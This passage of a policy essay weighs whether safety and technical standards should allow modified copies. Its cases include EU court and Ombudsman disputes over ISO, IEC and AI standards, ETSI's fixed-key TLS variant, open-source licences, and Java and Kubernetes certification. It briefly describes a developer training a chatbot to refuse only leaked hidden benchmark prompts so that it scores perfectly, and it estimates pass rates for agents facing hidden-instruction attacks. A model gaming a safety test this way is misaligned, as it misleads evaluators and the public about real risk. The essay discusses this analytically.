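The Commission had meanwhile applied the 2024 ruling more widely than ISO and the IEC thought it could. On 27 September 2024 it decided to release some of their international standards to people who had asked for them. The two organisations sued in the General Court on 6 December, in case T-631/24, to have the decision annulled. The Official Journal of the European Union's *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025) summarises their arguments:

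- The 2024 ruling covered only European harmonised standards, and the Commission never assessed whether an overriding public interest favoured disclosing international ones.
- Disclosure would damage their commercial interests, and the EU's international relations as well, because world trade agreements rely on ISO and IEC standards.
- By copying the standards without permission, the Commission deprived them of their property and paid no fair compensation. It was also willing to send copies to people anywhere in the world, including people to whom EU law doesn't apply.
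- The Commission should have consulted them first.

The General Court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. The cigarette judgment has probably weakened the first argument, since it requires free access to ISO standards. It doesn't defeat the argument, because the tobacco directive itself prescribes the ISO methods, and the standards in this dispute may not all have that kind of legal force. The judgment may help ISO and the IEC on compensation, because the Court has said that the EU should pay for free access.

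### Who pays if reading is free

Standards bodies defend their prices by saying that sales pay for running the secretariats, organising the ballots and keeping old standards up to date. The law firms on the winning side of the 2024 case predicted "a full reset" of European standardisation in a press release quoted by Euronews (2024). SBS (2024), the body that represents small businesses in European standards work, warned that the ruling must not harm small firms' participation. The ruling could do so if, for example, national bodies replaced their lost sales by charging experts more to sit on committees.

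Sales of standards don't pay for the largest contribution, the experts' time, which their employers mostly cover. Other organisations, including the IETF and OWASP, manage without sales. An opinion article, CircleID's *A Threat to Europe's Digital Human Rights Stewardship*, describes ISO and the IEC as among the last standards bodies to keep such practices. The closest comparison is ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which the EU recognises alongside CEN and CENELEC. Anyone can download ETSI's standards free, and members' fees pay for most of its work, but ETSI still forbids people to alter the texts. A body that writes harmonised standards can therefore fund free reading without an open licence. However, ETSI has many large telecoms companies as members, and a committee on toy safety might struggle to find similar sponsors.

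The EU could also pay the standards bodies directly. It already funds participation in standards work, with average annual grants of €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €1.65 million to SBS. A fee for each standard listed in the Official Journal would go further and replace some of the lost sales. Legislators could decide this when they consider the Commission's proposal for a new regulation to replace the 2012 one on standardisation. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology.

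The funding argument is stronger against altered copies than against free reading. Many companies will still buy a standard that they can read for free online but not download, because they want a copy to search, annotate and take into an audit. A free, altered copy that anyone could download would compete with the paid one. If public money replaced the sales, this objection would largely disappear, and opponents of forking would have to rely on the argument that altered copies cause confusion.

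### The inquiry into the AI committee

The 2024 ruling concerned finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying in Brussels, wanted to know who was writing the AI standards and what they discussed. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which drafts the standards, does not publish its members' employers or its minutes. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration. The group asked the Commission to publish the committee's minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and correct what it saw as domination by a few large technology companies.

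The Commission had already told the group that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce or for how they produce it. European Ombudsman Anjinho found this position hard to reconcile with the recent case law, as she wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025.

The Commission sent its full reply in February 2026. It accepted a duty to monitor the drafting. It reported that seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers and that it had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it rejected most of the group's demands. It argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the 2024 ruling doesn't apply to them, and that it would have to refuse requests for them because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It also said it didn't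 hold a list of the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

The Commission answered the complaint about industry dominance by citing a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence, because outsiders cannot enter the platform that holds the results, and a consultant with undisclosed clients could plausibly count as independent. The Commission's stronger evidence is that SBS chairs the working group responsible for the quality management standard and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on making the committee more inclusive.

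The Commission also opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI. That is a fair objection to the conflict rule but not to publishing affiliations. The IETF drafts equally technical standards on public mailing lists.

In an April letter, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had left open whether the public interest also requires disclosure of minutes and participant lists (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the case, 1974/2025/MIK, on 25 November 2026. Her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account,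 reviews the substance of a standard before approving it, and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. None of this binds the standards bodies, so for now outsiders can comment on a draft during its public enquiry but cannot find out who wrote it.

### A reader who finds an error

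A harmonised standard for software that looks for tumours in X-rays might require it to find 90 per cent of tumours, averaged over men and women. A hospital engineer who gets the text from the Commission could notice that a product which finds 98 per cent of men's tumours and 82 per cent of women's would pass. She might think each group should have to reach 90 per cent.

She can publish an article that explains the flaw, quotes the faulty clause and sets out a better rule in her own words. She can send the correction to her national standards body and comment when the next draft goes to public enquiry. She can also ask her government to make a formal objection. Only EU member states and the European Parliament can do this, on the grounds that a standard doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep the standard's reference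 in the Official Journal, restrict it or withdraw it. Restricting or withdrawing the reference changes the standard's legal effect but leaves the faulty clause in the text.

She needs the copyright holders' permission to post the standard with the clause rewritten or to circulate a translation. She could instead publish a one-line correction telling readers to apply the 90 per cent threshold to each group separately, which they could read next to the official text. For a single mistake, this achieves most of what a fork would. Free access makes the correction more useful, since before 2024 it would have helped only people who had bought the standard. Corrections work badly if the text needs changes on every page.

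Her correction makes the test stricter, because software that reaches 90 per cent in both groups also reaches it on average. A developer can therefore adopt it and keep the presumption of conformity. If she had loosened a needlessly strict test, a developer who followed her version could fail the official one and lose that presumption. She also cannot make an unwilling developer use the stricter test. The Dutch foundation was in the same position, because the tobacco companies had to meet the limits only as measured by the ISO method.

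## Does banning modification protect a standard's integrity?

Apart from lost sales, the main argument against forking is that a ban protects a standard's integrity. "Integrity" has at least three meanings, and a ban protects some of these better than others.

### Three meanings of "integrity"

Take the earlier example of a standard that gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. Somebody who says that its integrity is intact could mean that:

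- the wording is unaltered, so every copy contains the clause the committee approved;
- the name refers to one text, so two people who mention the standard have the same requirements in mind;
- the level of protection hasn't fallen, so the authorities still hear about incidents within 15 days.

A standard's wording, its name and the protection it provides can each be compromised without the others. A faithful French translation replaces all the wording but leaves the protection unchanged. If a consultancy changes 15 days to 60, publishes its version under a new title and lists the changes on the cover, the original text and name are unaffected, but people whose suppliers switch to the new version are less well protected. If the committee itself votes for the same change, official copies will be accurate and the name will still refer to an official text, but everyone will be less well protected.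 A ban on outsiders' changes would not prevent this, because it doesn't bind the issuing body.

### The argument for a ban

The argument that a ban protects integrity has four premises:

1. If the licence allows altered copies, people will publish them.
2. Some readers will mistake an altered copy for the original.
3. Some altered copies will be weaker than the original.
4. A verbatim-only licence prevents this.

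Modified copies of a standard do harm when they are both weaker than the original and mistaken for it. A weaker copy that everyone recognises as a different document misleads nobody, and mistaking a stricter copy for the original mostly causes inconvenience. Copies that are both weaker and misleading are probably more common than chance would suggest, because a company that wants credit for a standard it can't meet has a reason to produce one.

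The number of altered copies depends on what people gain by making them. Few people seem to want to alter RFCs, but more could want to alter AI safety standards, because meeting one may soon help a company win contracts or satisfy a regulator. That would give some companies a motive to weaken the text and engineers with better tests a motive to correct it.

Whether readers are misled depends on how the copy looks and who is reading. If the copy has the original's title, numbering and layout but differs in one number, almost nobody will notice without comparing the two line by line. ISO's labels for modified national standards show that specialists can cope with altered texts when the title warns them. However, many people who rely on a standard never open it. A hospital manager who reads "complies with S" in a sales brochure won't see a warning on the cover of S. The danger for that manager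 is a false claim of compliance, which a company can make without publishing an altered copy.

So altered copies probably would appear, and a few would be both weaker and misleading. The doubtful premise is the last one.

### Weaker rules in fresh words

Copyright protects the expression of a rule, but not the rule itself. The TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, excludes "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts" from copyright. A company that dislikes the 15-day deadline can therefore write its own standard, in its own words, that sets a 60-day deadline and keeps the other requirements. It has to avoid copying long passages or following the original's phrasing too closely, but courts tend to give short technical requirements limited protection because there are only so many ways to word them.

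An even easier method is for the company to publish one sentence: "Follow standard S, but report incidents within 60 days instead of 15." This produces a complete, weaker standard and copies almost nothing. The hospital engineer in the previous section could publish her stricter test for tumour software the same way. Copyright law can't allow her change and forbid the company's, because its rules don't depend on whether a change makes people safer.

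Supporters of a ban can reply that it still stops the copies that are easiest to make and most confusing. A cheat can make a near-perfect imitation by changing one number in the file. Rewriting the standard takes longer and produces a document that looks different, which prompts readers to ask how it differs. A ban is also fairly easy to enforce against literal copies. A copyright holder can send a website a notice and have the file taken down without going to court, whereas a notice against a paraphrase would probably fail.

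This is a good reply, but it supports a smaller claim than the original argument. A ban makes one kind of deception harder, and it mainly protects the wording. Copying the text also saves less effort than it used to, because a language model can now rewrite a long standard in minutes. The rewritten version still won't look like the original, but a company can reduce that difference by giving it a similar name.

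### How ETSI varied the internet's encryption protocol

In 2018 ETSI published a variant of Transport Layer Security (TLS), an IETF standard that outsiders had no permission to alter. TLS encrypts the traffic between, for example, a browser and a bank's website.

The dispute was about how the two ends of a connection agree on a secret key, using a method called Diffie-Hellman. In an example with unrealistically small numbers, both sides know the numbers 5 and 23. The browser picks a secret number, 7, and sends the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17. The server picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The browser then calculates the remainder of 10⁷, the server calculates the remainder of 17³, and both get 14, which is the key. An eavesdropper sees the 17 and the 10, but can't work out the key when the numbers are a realistic size.

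In TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, both sides are meant to pick new secret numbers for each connection and then discard them. This provides forward secrecy, which means that someone who records the encrypted traffic and breaks into the server a year later won't find a key that decrypts it. Earlier versions offered forward secrecy as an option. If the server instead reuses the same secret number, anyone who obtains it can combine it with each browser's public number from a recording to calculate the shared secret.

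Some companies, mostly banks, wanted that ability. They copied encrypted traffic to monitoring devices that held the server's keys to look for malware, stolen data and faults. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, a financial industry body called BITS asked the IETF to keep this possible in TLS 1.3. Some participants proposed letting servers reuse their secret number, but after much discussion the IETF decided not to standardise the idea. BITS then took it to ETSI.

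On 19 July 2017, the IETF's security area directors formally asked ETSI to rename a project known as "mcTLS". They objected in *IETF Security Area Director Concerns with McTLS* (Moriarty and Rescorla, 2017) that developers and users would confuse it with TLS, and that it had a different purpose, to let third parties monitor traffic. On 11 August, ETSI pointed out in its *Reply LS to IETF Security area directors on middlebox* (2017) that the IETF's TLS was itself derived from Netscape's Secure Sockets Layer, and that another standards body had built on TLS without complaint. But ETSI also said it did not plan to use the name TLS except when referring to the IETF's standards.

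In October 2018 ETSI published a specification for "Enterprise TLS", or eTLS, and promoted it as "created by industry, for industry" (ETSI, 2018). The IETF wrote to ETSI again on 5 December, reminding it of the IETF's earlier statement and asserting copyright and change control over all TLS specifications. It argued that the reused key made eTLS a "qualitatively different protocol that should be named accordingly", and asked for action by 18 January 2019 (IETF, 2018).

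ETSI answered on 24 January, six days late. It defended the specification, saying that banks have audit duties and that companies need to detect malware and theft of customer data, and it called "TLS" a generic term. But ETSI (2019) agreed to rename the protocol Enterprise Transport Security (ETS) "to avoid any confusion", and the new name appeared in the March 2019 version. On 26 February, before that version came out, the protocol was added to the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2019-9191. The entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, *CVE-2019-9191* (2019), lists ETS as the vulnerable product because it lacks per-session forward secrecy, and rates the severity as medium, at 5.9 out of 10.

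### What the TLS dispute protected

ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (August 2019 version) mostly defines its protocol by reference to TLS 1.3. It specifies the same messages and procedures with two differences: the server uses a fixed key, and its certificate discloses this and describes who may hold the key. Here a recognised standards body applied the "follow S, except" method to one of the most important protocols on the internet. The IETF's ban on altered RFCs didn't prevent this, because ETSI could refer to the IETF's text without altering it.

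The main thing at stake was the name, and the IETF largely protected it by complaining publicly and holding ETSI to what it had said in 2017. The December letter mentioned copyright, but copyright doesn't normally cover a name as short as "TLS", and the letter made no trademark claim. The public pressure worked because ETSI is an established body that has a reputation to lose and deals regularly with the IETF. An anonymous copier, or a company about to lose a contract, might have ignored the letter.

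Renaming the protocol did not restore its protection. It still used a fixed key, and the August 2019 text describes the loss of forward secrecy as "deliberate". Whether this lowered anyone's protection depends on what companies would have used instead. ETSI argued that companies unable to inspect TLS 1.3 would block it and fall back on older, less secure versions. It also suggested using the fixed key only inside a company's network and ordinary TLS 1.3 for outside connections. EFF replied that public web servers might also adopt the weaker method, deliberately or by accident, and that a company that controls its servers can record what it needs there without decrypting traffic later.

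The certificate notice doesn't ensure that people using a connection know what ETSI changed, although anyone who reads the specification can see the changes exactly. An ordinary TLS 1.3 browser connects to an ETS server without detecting any difference, and ETSI doesn't require browsers to display or act on the notice. An optional variant omits the notice if whoever runs the connecting computer has learned of the inspection another way, such as through an acceptable use policy.

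The case also shows that a standard's own wording can weaken its protection even if nobody forks it. In a draft guide on inspecting TLS 1.3 traffic, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) gave Diffie-Hellman keys with a limited lifetime as one option. In the final guide, NIST (2025) describes the set-ups it demonstrated as "standards-compliant". That description was at least arguable. In March 2026 Mattsson, a participant in the IETF's TLS working group, wrote that he didn't think the 2018 RFC permitted fixed keys but agreed that it was unclear.

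The group then worked to close the gap. On 23 March, Turner (2026), in *WG Consensus Call*, asked participants whether the revision of TLS 1.3 should prohibit reusing a key share, the public number each side sends, between connections. The draft then only advised against it. By 24 April, Ginoza (2026), writing in *AUTH48* for the centre that produces RFCs, noted that there seemed to be consensus for the ban and that it had been added to the draft on 9 April. Nick Sullivan pointed out on the mailing list that the ban stops a server from sending the same number twice, but the server could still derive a series of different-looking numbers from one stored secret, and the browser couldn't tell.

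Unlike the copyright ban, a revision like this makes ETSI's method a breach of the IETF's own standard, so a company that uses the method cannot also claim to follow TLS 1.3. ETSI can still publish its specification, and companies can still use it under its own name.

### Old copies of OWASP's checklist

OWASP's AISVS is a useful test of whether allowing copies causes confusion, because its licence permits them and GitHub makes copying easy. Pressing GitHub's "fork" button copies the whole project into the user's own account, normally under the same name. The user need not change anything, and the more likely problem is that the copy becomes outdated as OWASP updates its text.

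GitHub doesn't automatically update copies of OWASP's standard, so their owners have to bring in later changes themselves. Many people who copy a project to propose one edit have no reason to return. Suppose OWASP adds a requirement in June that an application must log every action an AI agent takes. An auditor who uses a copy from March will pass applications that don't do this. If OWASP has only added requirements, the old copy is looser than the current text, even though nobody has loosened it. The auditor may not be able to tell the two texts apart by version number, because the volunteers kept the text in a folder labelled 1.0 while they were still drafting it.

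The fork button provides some protection because the copy's front page shows which project it came from and how many changes it is behind. A careful auditor would notice this, but someone who follows a link straight to a single file's plain text would not, nor would someone reading a copy that another person downloaded and posted elsewhere.

A verbatim-only licence would not stop outdated copies from circulating, because it allows people to share exact copies of old editions. ISO's ban on sharing would reduce the number of outdated copies in public, but customers would still have old editions on their own computers. The IETF has the same difficulty. Its 2018 text of TLS 1.3, RFC 8446, became obsolete when the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) announced the revision on 11 July, but anyone may still circulate it. The revision has a different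 number, though, so a reader who sees "RFC 8446" can look up whether it has been replaced.

Technical checks protect a standard's wording better than a licence does. Git, the software underneath GitHub, gives each saved state of a project an identifier calculated from its contents and history, so changing even a comma produces a different identifier. If an auditor records the identifier, anyone can later check which text was used, even if the copy came from a stranger. ETSI has a simpler rule. If copies differ, the PDF in the public delivery folder on its website prevails. Neither method stops people from making altered copies, but both let readers check a copy they doubt.

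The AISVS therefore gives limited support to the confusion argument. Readers can end up with the wrong text under the standard's name, but this most commonly happens without anyone altering the text. An issuing body can prevent much of it by numbering every release and saying where to find the current one.

### Keeping test questions secret

A separate reason to keep part of a safety standard closed is that some tests stop working once test-takers know the questions. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, designed its AILuminate benchmark with this in mind. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, tests how chatbots respond to about 24,000 prompts, half of them for practice and half hidden. The prompts cover twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. Software judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. The chatbot's grade, from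 "Poor" to "Excellent", depends mainly on how often its answers break the rules compared with those of a reference system.

Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1 per cent of prompts of this kind, or about 120 of the 12,000 hidden ones. If its developer obtained the hidden prompts, it could train the chatbot to refuse only those 120. The chatbot would then get a perfect score but still give unsafe answers to 1 per cent of new questions from the public. This could also happen unintentionally, since leaked prompts can end up in training data collected from the web.

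There is a strong case for keeping test prompts secret, but secrecy doesn't depend on banning modification. A licence that allowed only verbatim copying would be useless, because a developer could train on an exact copy of the hidden prompts and ruin the test. An altered copy would do less damage, because the developer would be training on the wrong questions. MLCommons protects its test by not publishing the hidden prompts. It has released 1,200 of the practice prompts under an open licence that allows modification, without revealing the hidden half.

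Only a safety benchmark's test prompts need to be secret. The issuing body can publish the hazard list, the rules for judging answers and the thresholds for each grade, and let others modify them all. Someone who disagreed with the hazard list could then fork it and write new hidden prompts. The two benchmarks would need different names because their scores would not be directly comparable, but neither would make the other easier to cheat on.

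When the questions are secret, outsiders can't spot a badly worded prompt or an answer that the software has misjudged. The issuing body can reduce this problem by letting a few independent reviewers see the questions in confidence. It also has to replace the questions from time to time, because a developer who runs the chatbot on its own servers could record them as they arrive. It can publish the retired questions, which lets outsiders check how good the old test was without helping anyone pass the new one.

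## Controlling the name instead of the text

The IETF's dispute with ETSI over TLS ended when ETSI renamed its protocol without changing it. Open-source projects treat the name and the text separately from the start. They let anyone alter the work but control use of the name, sometimes with a test, to keep altered copies from passing as the original.

### Licences that nobody may alter

Open-source licences are themselves standards, since each is a published set of terms that many parties agree to use. One of the best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets people alter any program it covers, provided the altered versions they distribute carry the GPL too. However, the notice at the top of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License* (2007) permits only verbatim copies of the licence itself, with the words "changing it is not allowed".

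In practice the foundation is less strict than this. Sniffen (2003), a post to a mailing list of the Debian operating system project, quotes the foundation's founder, Richard Stallman, explaining that anyone may write a modified licence using the GPL's terms and conditions. They need permission to reuse the preamble, which gives the foundation's reasons, and the result "is not the GPL". They also can't use the new licence for a program that the GPL already covers.

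Sniffen looked for a flaw in the rule. He had altered Emacs, a text editor under the GPL, and asked whether he could give his version to a friend with the GPL's terms copied word for word under the title "Sniffen GPL". The friend would have the same rights as under the original GPL. But anyone else who came across the "Sniffen GPL" would have to compare the two line by line to find that out, so even a harmless change of name makes some extra work for readers.

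### Clause 4 of the Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves licences as open source, requires an approved licence to let people modify the software and distribute the result. Clause 4 of its definition allows the licence to protect the original in two ways. The licence may require modified software to carry "a different name or version number". It may also require people to distribute the original source code unchanged, with their changes in separate patch files that are applied when the program is built. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that users have a right to know who is responsible for their software, and that authors need to protect their reputations and know what they are being asked to support.

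Like the hospital engineer's one-line correction to the tumour standard, a patch file lets readers set the change beside the official text. For a safety standard, though, a new name would be better protection than a new version number. If a stranger altered version 2.0 and called the result version 2.1, most people would take it for an official update.

Clause 4 permits these conditions but doesn't require them. The Creative Commons licence on OWASP's AISVS requires people to say that they changed the text, but not to retitle it. OWASP would have to rely on its rights in its name to stop someone from circulating a weakened checklist under the old title.

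### What near-duplicate licences cost

Programmers and companies were free to write their own licences, and many did. The Open Source Initiative reported in *The License Proliferation Project* (2006) that it had received hundreds of licences and approved about 60, many of them legally incompatible with others. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a review of research on licence management, attributes the growth in licences to people customising them for particular legal, ethical or technological needs.

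The Open Source Initiative's *Report of License Proliferation Committee and draft FAQ* (2006) found three complaints about licence proliferation. Individuals and small companies found it hard to choose a licence. Larger companies found that some licences didn't work together, and that it took a long time to read all the licences in a product with many components. The committee sorted 58 licences into groups. Nine were popular or had strong communities. Nine were redundant, such as the X.Net licence, which duplicated the MIT licence. Another 24 were specific to their authors, so nobody else could reuse them.

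Tiny differences can make licences incompatible. Suppose a licence requires every copy of a program to carry that licence and no other, and a company makes its own version of the licence by replacing the author's name with its own. The two licences grant the same rights, but nobody can combine a program under one with a program under the other, because the combination would have to carry both and neither allows that.

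The committee also noted that a popular licence has "an established interpretive tradition", meaning that people broadly agree on what its clauses require, and judges may take notice of that. A fork starts without this tradition, even if its wording is better. Similarly, an auditor who has applied a safety standard for five years knows how companies and regulators read its vague clauses, and would have to learn this again for a rewritten standard.

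Bad forks are also hard to get rid of. McCoy Smith, who sat on the committee, recalled in a 2012 email that its report had led few people to retire their licences voluntarily, though he thought new ones were appearing more slowly. The OSI later recommended that a new licence should have to fill a gap left by existing ones.

Raw counts of licence variants overstate the problem. Zacchiroli (2022), in *A Large-scale Dataset of (Open Source) License Text Variants*, collected 6.5 million unique licence files from public code, while SPDX, a widely used catalogue, recognises about 500 licences. But *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)* (2023) found that many variants of the MIT licence differ only in their copyright notices, which makes them closer to ISO's identical national adoptions than to forks.

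Software licences are also an imperfect comparison for safety standards, because a program has to obey the licence of every component inside it, while a chatbot's developer can often pick one security standard and ignore the rest. Forks of a safety standard would therefore cause fewer problems than forks of a licence when people combine texts, but about as many when they choose and interpret them.

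### Java and the coffee-cup logo

A name protects people better if products must pass a test to use it. Sun Microsystems launched the programming language Java in the mid-1990s, promising that a program written once would run on any computer. This required every company's version of Java to behave alike. Sun let other companies adapt its code under licence, but only products that passed its test suite could carry the "Java Compatible" logo.

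Each licensee ran the tests on its own product. The tests covered the language, the standard library of ready-made functions, and the virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs on a particular computer. Major releases of Java came with their own tests, and Microsoft's 1996 licence required it to keep up with them.

In 1997 Microsoft released a version of Java with its Internet Explorer 4.0 browser. It left out Sun's standard method for connecting Java programs to code in other languages, and Microsoft's programming tools added features that worked only with Microsoft's version. Sun said the product failed its compatibility tests, and sued in October. In March 1998 a federal judge in California barred Microsoft from using the "Java Compatible" logo on the products that failed, and in November he ordered the company to bring its Java into line with Sun's.

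In 1999 an appeals court set aside the November order because the judge had not decided whether the compatibility rules limited Microsoft's copyright licence or were separate promises in a contract. The judge then decided they were separate promises and reinstated the order under California's unfair competition law. The companies settled in January 2001, with Microsoft paying Sun $20 million and accepting a permanent ban on using the logo. The appeal had not affected the logo order, so Sun's control of the mark held up better than its copyright claim.

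Losing the mark did little commercial harm to Microsoft, because its version of Java reached users with Windows and Internet Explorer whether or not it carried the mark. A conformity mark has the most power over companies whose customers look for it, and a dominant AI developer might decide that its customers don't look for one.

### Certified Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open-source software for running applications across large numbers of computers. Many companies sell their own versions, and the licence lets them modify the code freely. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that looks after Kubernetes, wanted those versions to remain compatible. It advises projects to set up a conformance programme instead of limiting people's rights to the code.

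The company that sells a product tests it with free, open-source tools. The tests are a marked subset of the Kubernetes project's own tests, and they check whether the product supports the functions that applications rely on. A run can take an hour or more, and the company may not skip any test. The company then posts the complete log, with directions for repeating the run, in a public repository, where CNCF checks that the log includes every required test and that all of them passed. A committee of the Kubernetes project, not the companies selling products, controls what the tests must cover.

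Certification applies to a particular version. Kubernetes (2017) announced at the launch that the requirements would change with each release. Under the Linux Foundation's 2024 terms, a company can certify a new product against the current version or either of the two before it, and must state the version near the mark. Permission to use the mark lasts until 12 months after that version's release or nine months after the next one's, whichever is later. If one version came out on 1 January and the next on 1 May, permission for the older version would end the following 1 February. A company can keep using the mark for longer if it certifies each later version and makes that version available to the same customers.

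A company can also lose the mark early. It must let customers run the tests themselves. If a customer's run fails, or a modified product no longer conforms, the Linux Foundation can send the company a notice. If the product does not pass again within 30 days, the company must remove the mark from its website and marketing material. CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance* lists more than 90 certified products.

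Sun had to sue a competitor, but Kubernetes spreads the checking among the sellers, CNCF and the customers. This is easier because compatibility is fairly simple to test, since the software either returns the required answer or it doesn't. A certified product may still be slow or badly secured. For a programme about running AI workloads on Kubernetes, CNCF has settled for supplementing the ordinary tests with a reviewed checklist, in which companies assess themselves and link to public evidence.

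### The proposal to open RFCs

Thomson, Rescorla and Terriberry (2023), three IETF participants, proposed bringing the open-source approach to internet standards in *Request to the Trustees of the IETF Trust*. The Trust would let anyone alter newer RFCs, provided that the altered text identified the original and credited its authors, and that any new version of a protocol had a different name. The Trust could waive the naming condition, for instance if the IETF handed a protocol over to another organisation.

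Their main reason was maintenance. The IETF could run short of experts on a protocol, lose interest in it or, in the worst case, stop functioning, and under the current licence nobody else could publish a revised text without tracking down every contributor. At the IETF's November 2023 meeting, Thomson gave the example of NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network, and asked whether the IETF wanted to keep publishing new versions of it. He also argued that people find it hard to hand over control of their work when they know they won't get it back, and that open-source projects manage this risk by giving everyone the right to fork.

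Halpern (2023), who had edited the IETF's 2020 advice to the Trust, called this "a very bad idea". The IETF's participants work hard to reach an agreement that everyone can accept, and a standard is valuable to manufacturers because they need to build only one version. If anyone who dislikes the agreement can issue another, that value disappears. He later complained that the draft described no problem serious enough to justify abandoning a long-established policy.

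Rescorla answered that the policy prevents very little. The IETF holds a trademark in "IETF" but not in the names of its protocols, so anyone can already describe a protocol in new words, change it, and publish the result under the same name and even the same RFC number. He agreed that competing versions are undesirable, but thought another organisation should be able to take over a neglected protocol.

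Eliot Lear's objection matters most for AI. He feared that one regulator would adopt an altered version and other regulators would choose others, so a manufacturer selling in several countries would have to support them all. He recalled that he had had to remind ETSI, ISO and the International Telecommunication Union that they couldn't republish altered versions of the IETF's work, although Rescorla replied that ETSI had extended TLS without altering its text. Lear wanted an approval process for other organisations that ask to alter a text. Ted Hardie also preferred to decide case by case. He warned that several groups would probably fork SIP, the protocol that sets up many internet phone calls, in different directions, so fewer phone systems would work together.

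Thomson objected to any such gatekeeper. He thought gatekeepers tended to make the right decisions only because sensible people happened to be in charge. He also pointed to an earlier case in which the IETF had to loosen its rules for registering technical codes because people were deliberately avoiding registration. He thought a ban doesn't stop the forks the IETF dislikes and probably stops some it would welcome.

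The IETF's minutes record the outcome of the meeting as "More work is needed". Thomson and colleagues never posted a second version, and the draft expired in March 2024.

The naming condition would have given people who forked a protocol a reason to choose a new name, since they could then have reused hundreds of pages of careful wording. At present, they have to rewrite the text anyway and gain nothing by renaming the protocol. The condition would not have bound people who rewrote a protocol in their own words.

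### An imagined fork of an AI security standard

Suppose a nonprofit issues the Agent Security Baseline 2.0 (ASB), a standard for AI agents that handle email. It publishes the text under an open licence that requires forks to give credit, list their changes and take a new name. It also registers "ASB" and "ASB Checked" as trademarks.

One clause of ASB 2.0 requires an agent to get a person's approval before sending any message. A group of hospitals finds that staff approve 400 messages a day without reading them. It publishes Clinic Agent Rules 1.0, "based on ASB 2.0". These rules require approval only for messages to new recipients, but they limit an agent to 50 messages an hour. The change is mixed because some agents that fail ASB will pass the hospitals' rules, but an agent that asks for approval every time will fail them if it has no hourly limit.

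A supplier that follows the hospitals' Clinic Agent Rules can claim conformity with those rules, but not with ASB. A hospital can ask for the Clinic Agent Rules in its contracts, and an insurer that trusts only ASB can turn the supplier down. The nonprofit can watch how the hospitals' clause performs and adopt it if it works.

Other companies might behave less well, and the nonprofit's options would depend on what they did:

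| What a company does | Can the nonprofit use its copyright licence? | Can it use its rights in the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies ASB, deletes the approval clause and keeps the title | Yes, because the company broke the naming condition | Yes |
| Writes weaker rules in fresh words and calls them "ASB Essentials" | No | Probably, because customers could think that the nonprofit issued them |
| Writes weaker rules in fresh words under an unrelated name | No | No |
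| Leaves ASB alone but puts "ASB Checked" on an untested product | No | Yes |

The third company has done nothing wrong, and customers can judge its rules for themselves. The copyright licence helps only against the first company. If the nonprofit could afford only one protection, control of the name would be more useful than the licence.

The test behind the mark is harder to design than the one for Kubernetes, because an AI agent may resist an attack on one attempt and fall for it on the next. If a hidden instruction fools an agent 2 per cent of the time, and ASB allows no successful attacks in 50 attempts, the agent has about a 36 per cent chance of passing (0.98⁵⁰). If its maker runs the test three times and submits only the best result, the chance rises to about 74 per cent. With 300 attempts in a single run, it would fall to about 0.2 per cent. The nonprofit would have to fix the number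 of attempts, and either require companies to report every run or have someone else do the testing. A customer's failed run would also be weaker evidence against a product than it is for Kubernetes, since a sound product would sometimes fail too.

### The cost and reach of a mark

Nearly every country grants copyright as soon as someone writes a text, but a trademark owner normally has to register the mark, watch for misuse and act on it. In the United States, an owner that lets others use a mark without checking quality can lose it. Sun could afford more than three years of litigation, but a volunteer project could not. The Kubernetes programme is cheaper because customers can check a public list of certified products and catch a false claim without a lawyer, though somebody still has to maintain the tests and review the results. A trademark makes sense for a standard that buyers ask for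 by name, but is probably a waste of money if few people use the standard.

Trademark rights also stop at national borders. An international system lets an owner apply in many countries at once, but each country can refuse, and in many countries the right generally goes to whoever registers first. A descriptive title such as "AI Safety Standard" is difficult to register almost anywhere. An issuing body can reduce the problem by choosing a distinctive name early and registering it in the main markets, which for AI are few. Elsewhere it would have to rely on customers checking its public list.

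The most serious objection is that the name's owner can deny it to a critic who is right. In 2006 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Debian that it couldn't call its version Firefox unless Mozilla approved the changes. Debian wanted to repair security holes in older versions on its own schedule, so it distributed the browser as "Iceweasel" for about ten years. Its users got the repairs, though many of them probably didn't recognize the new name.

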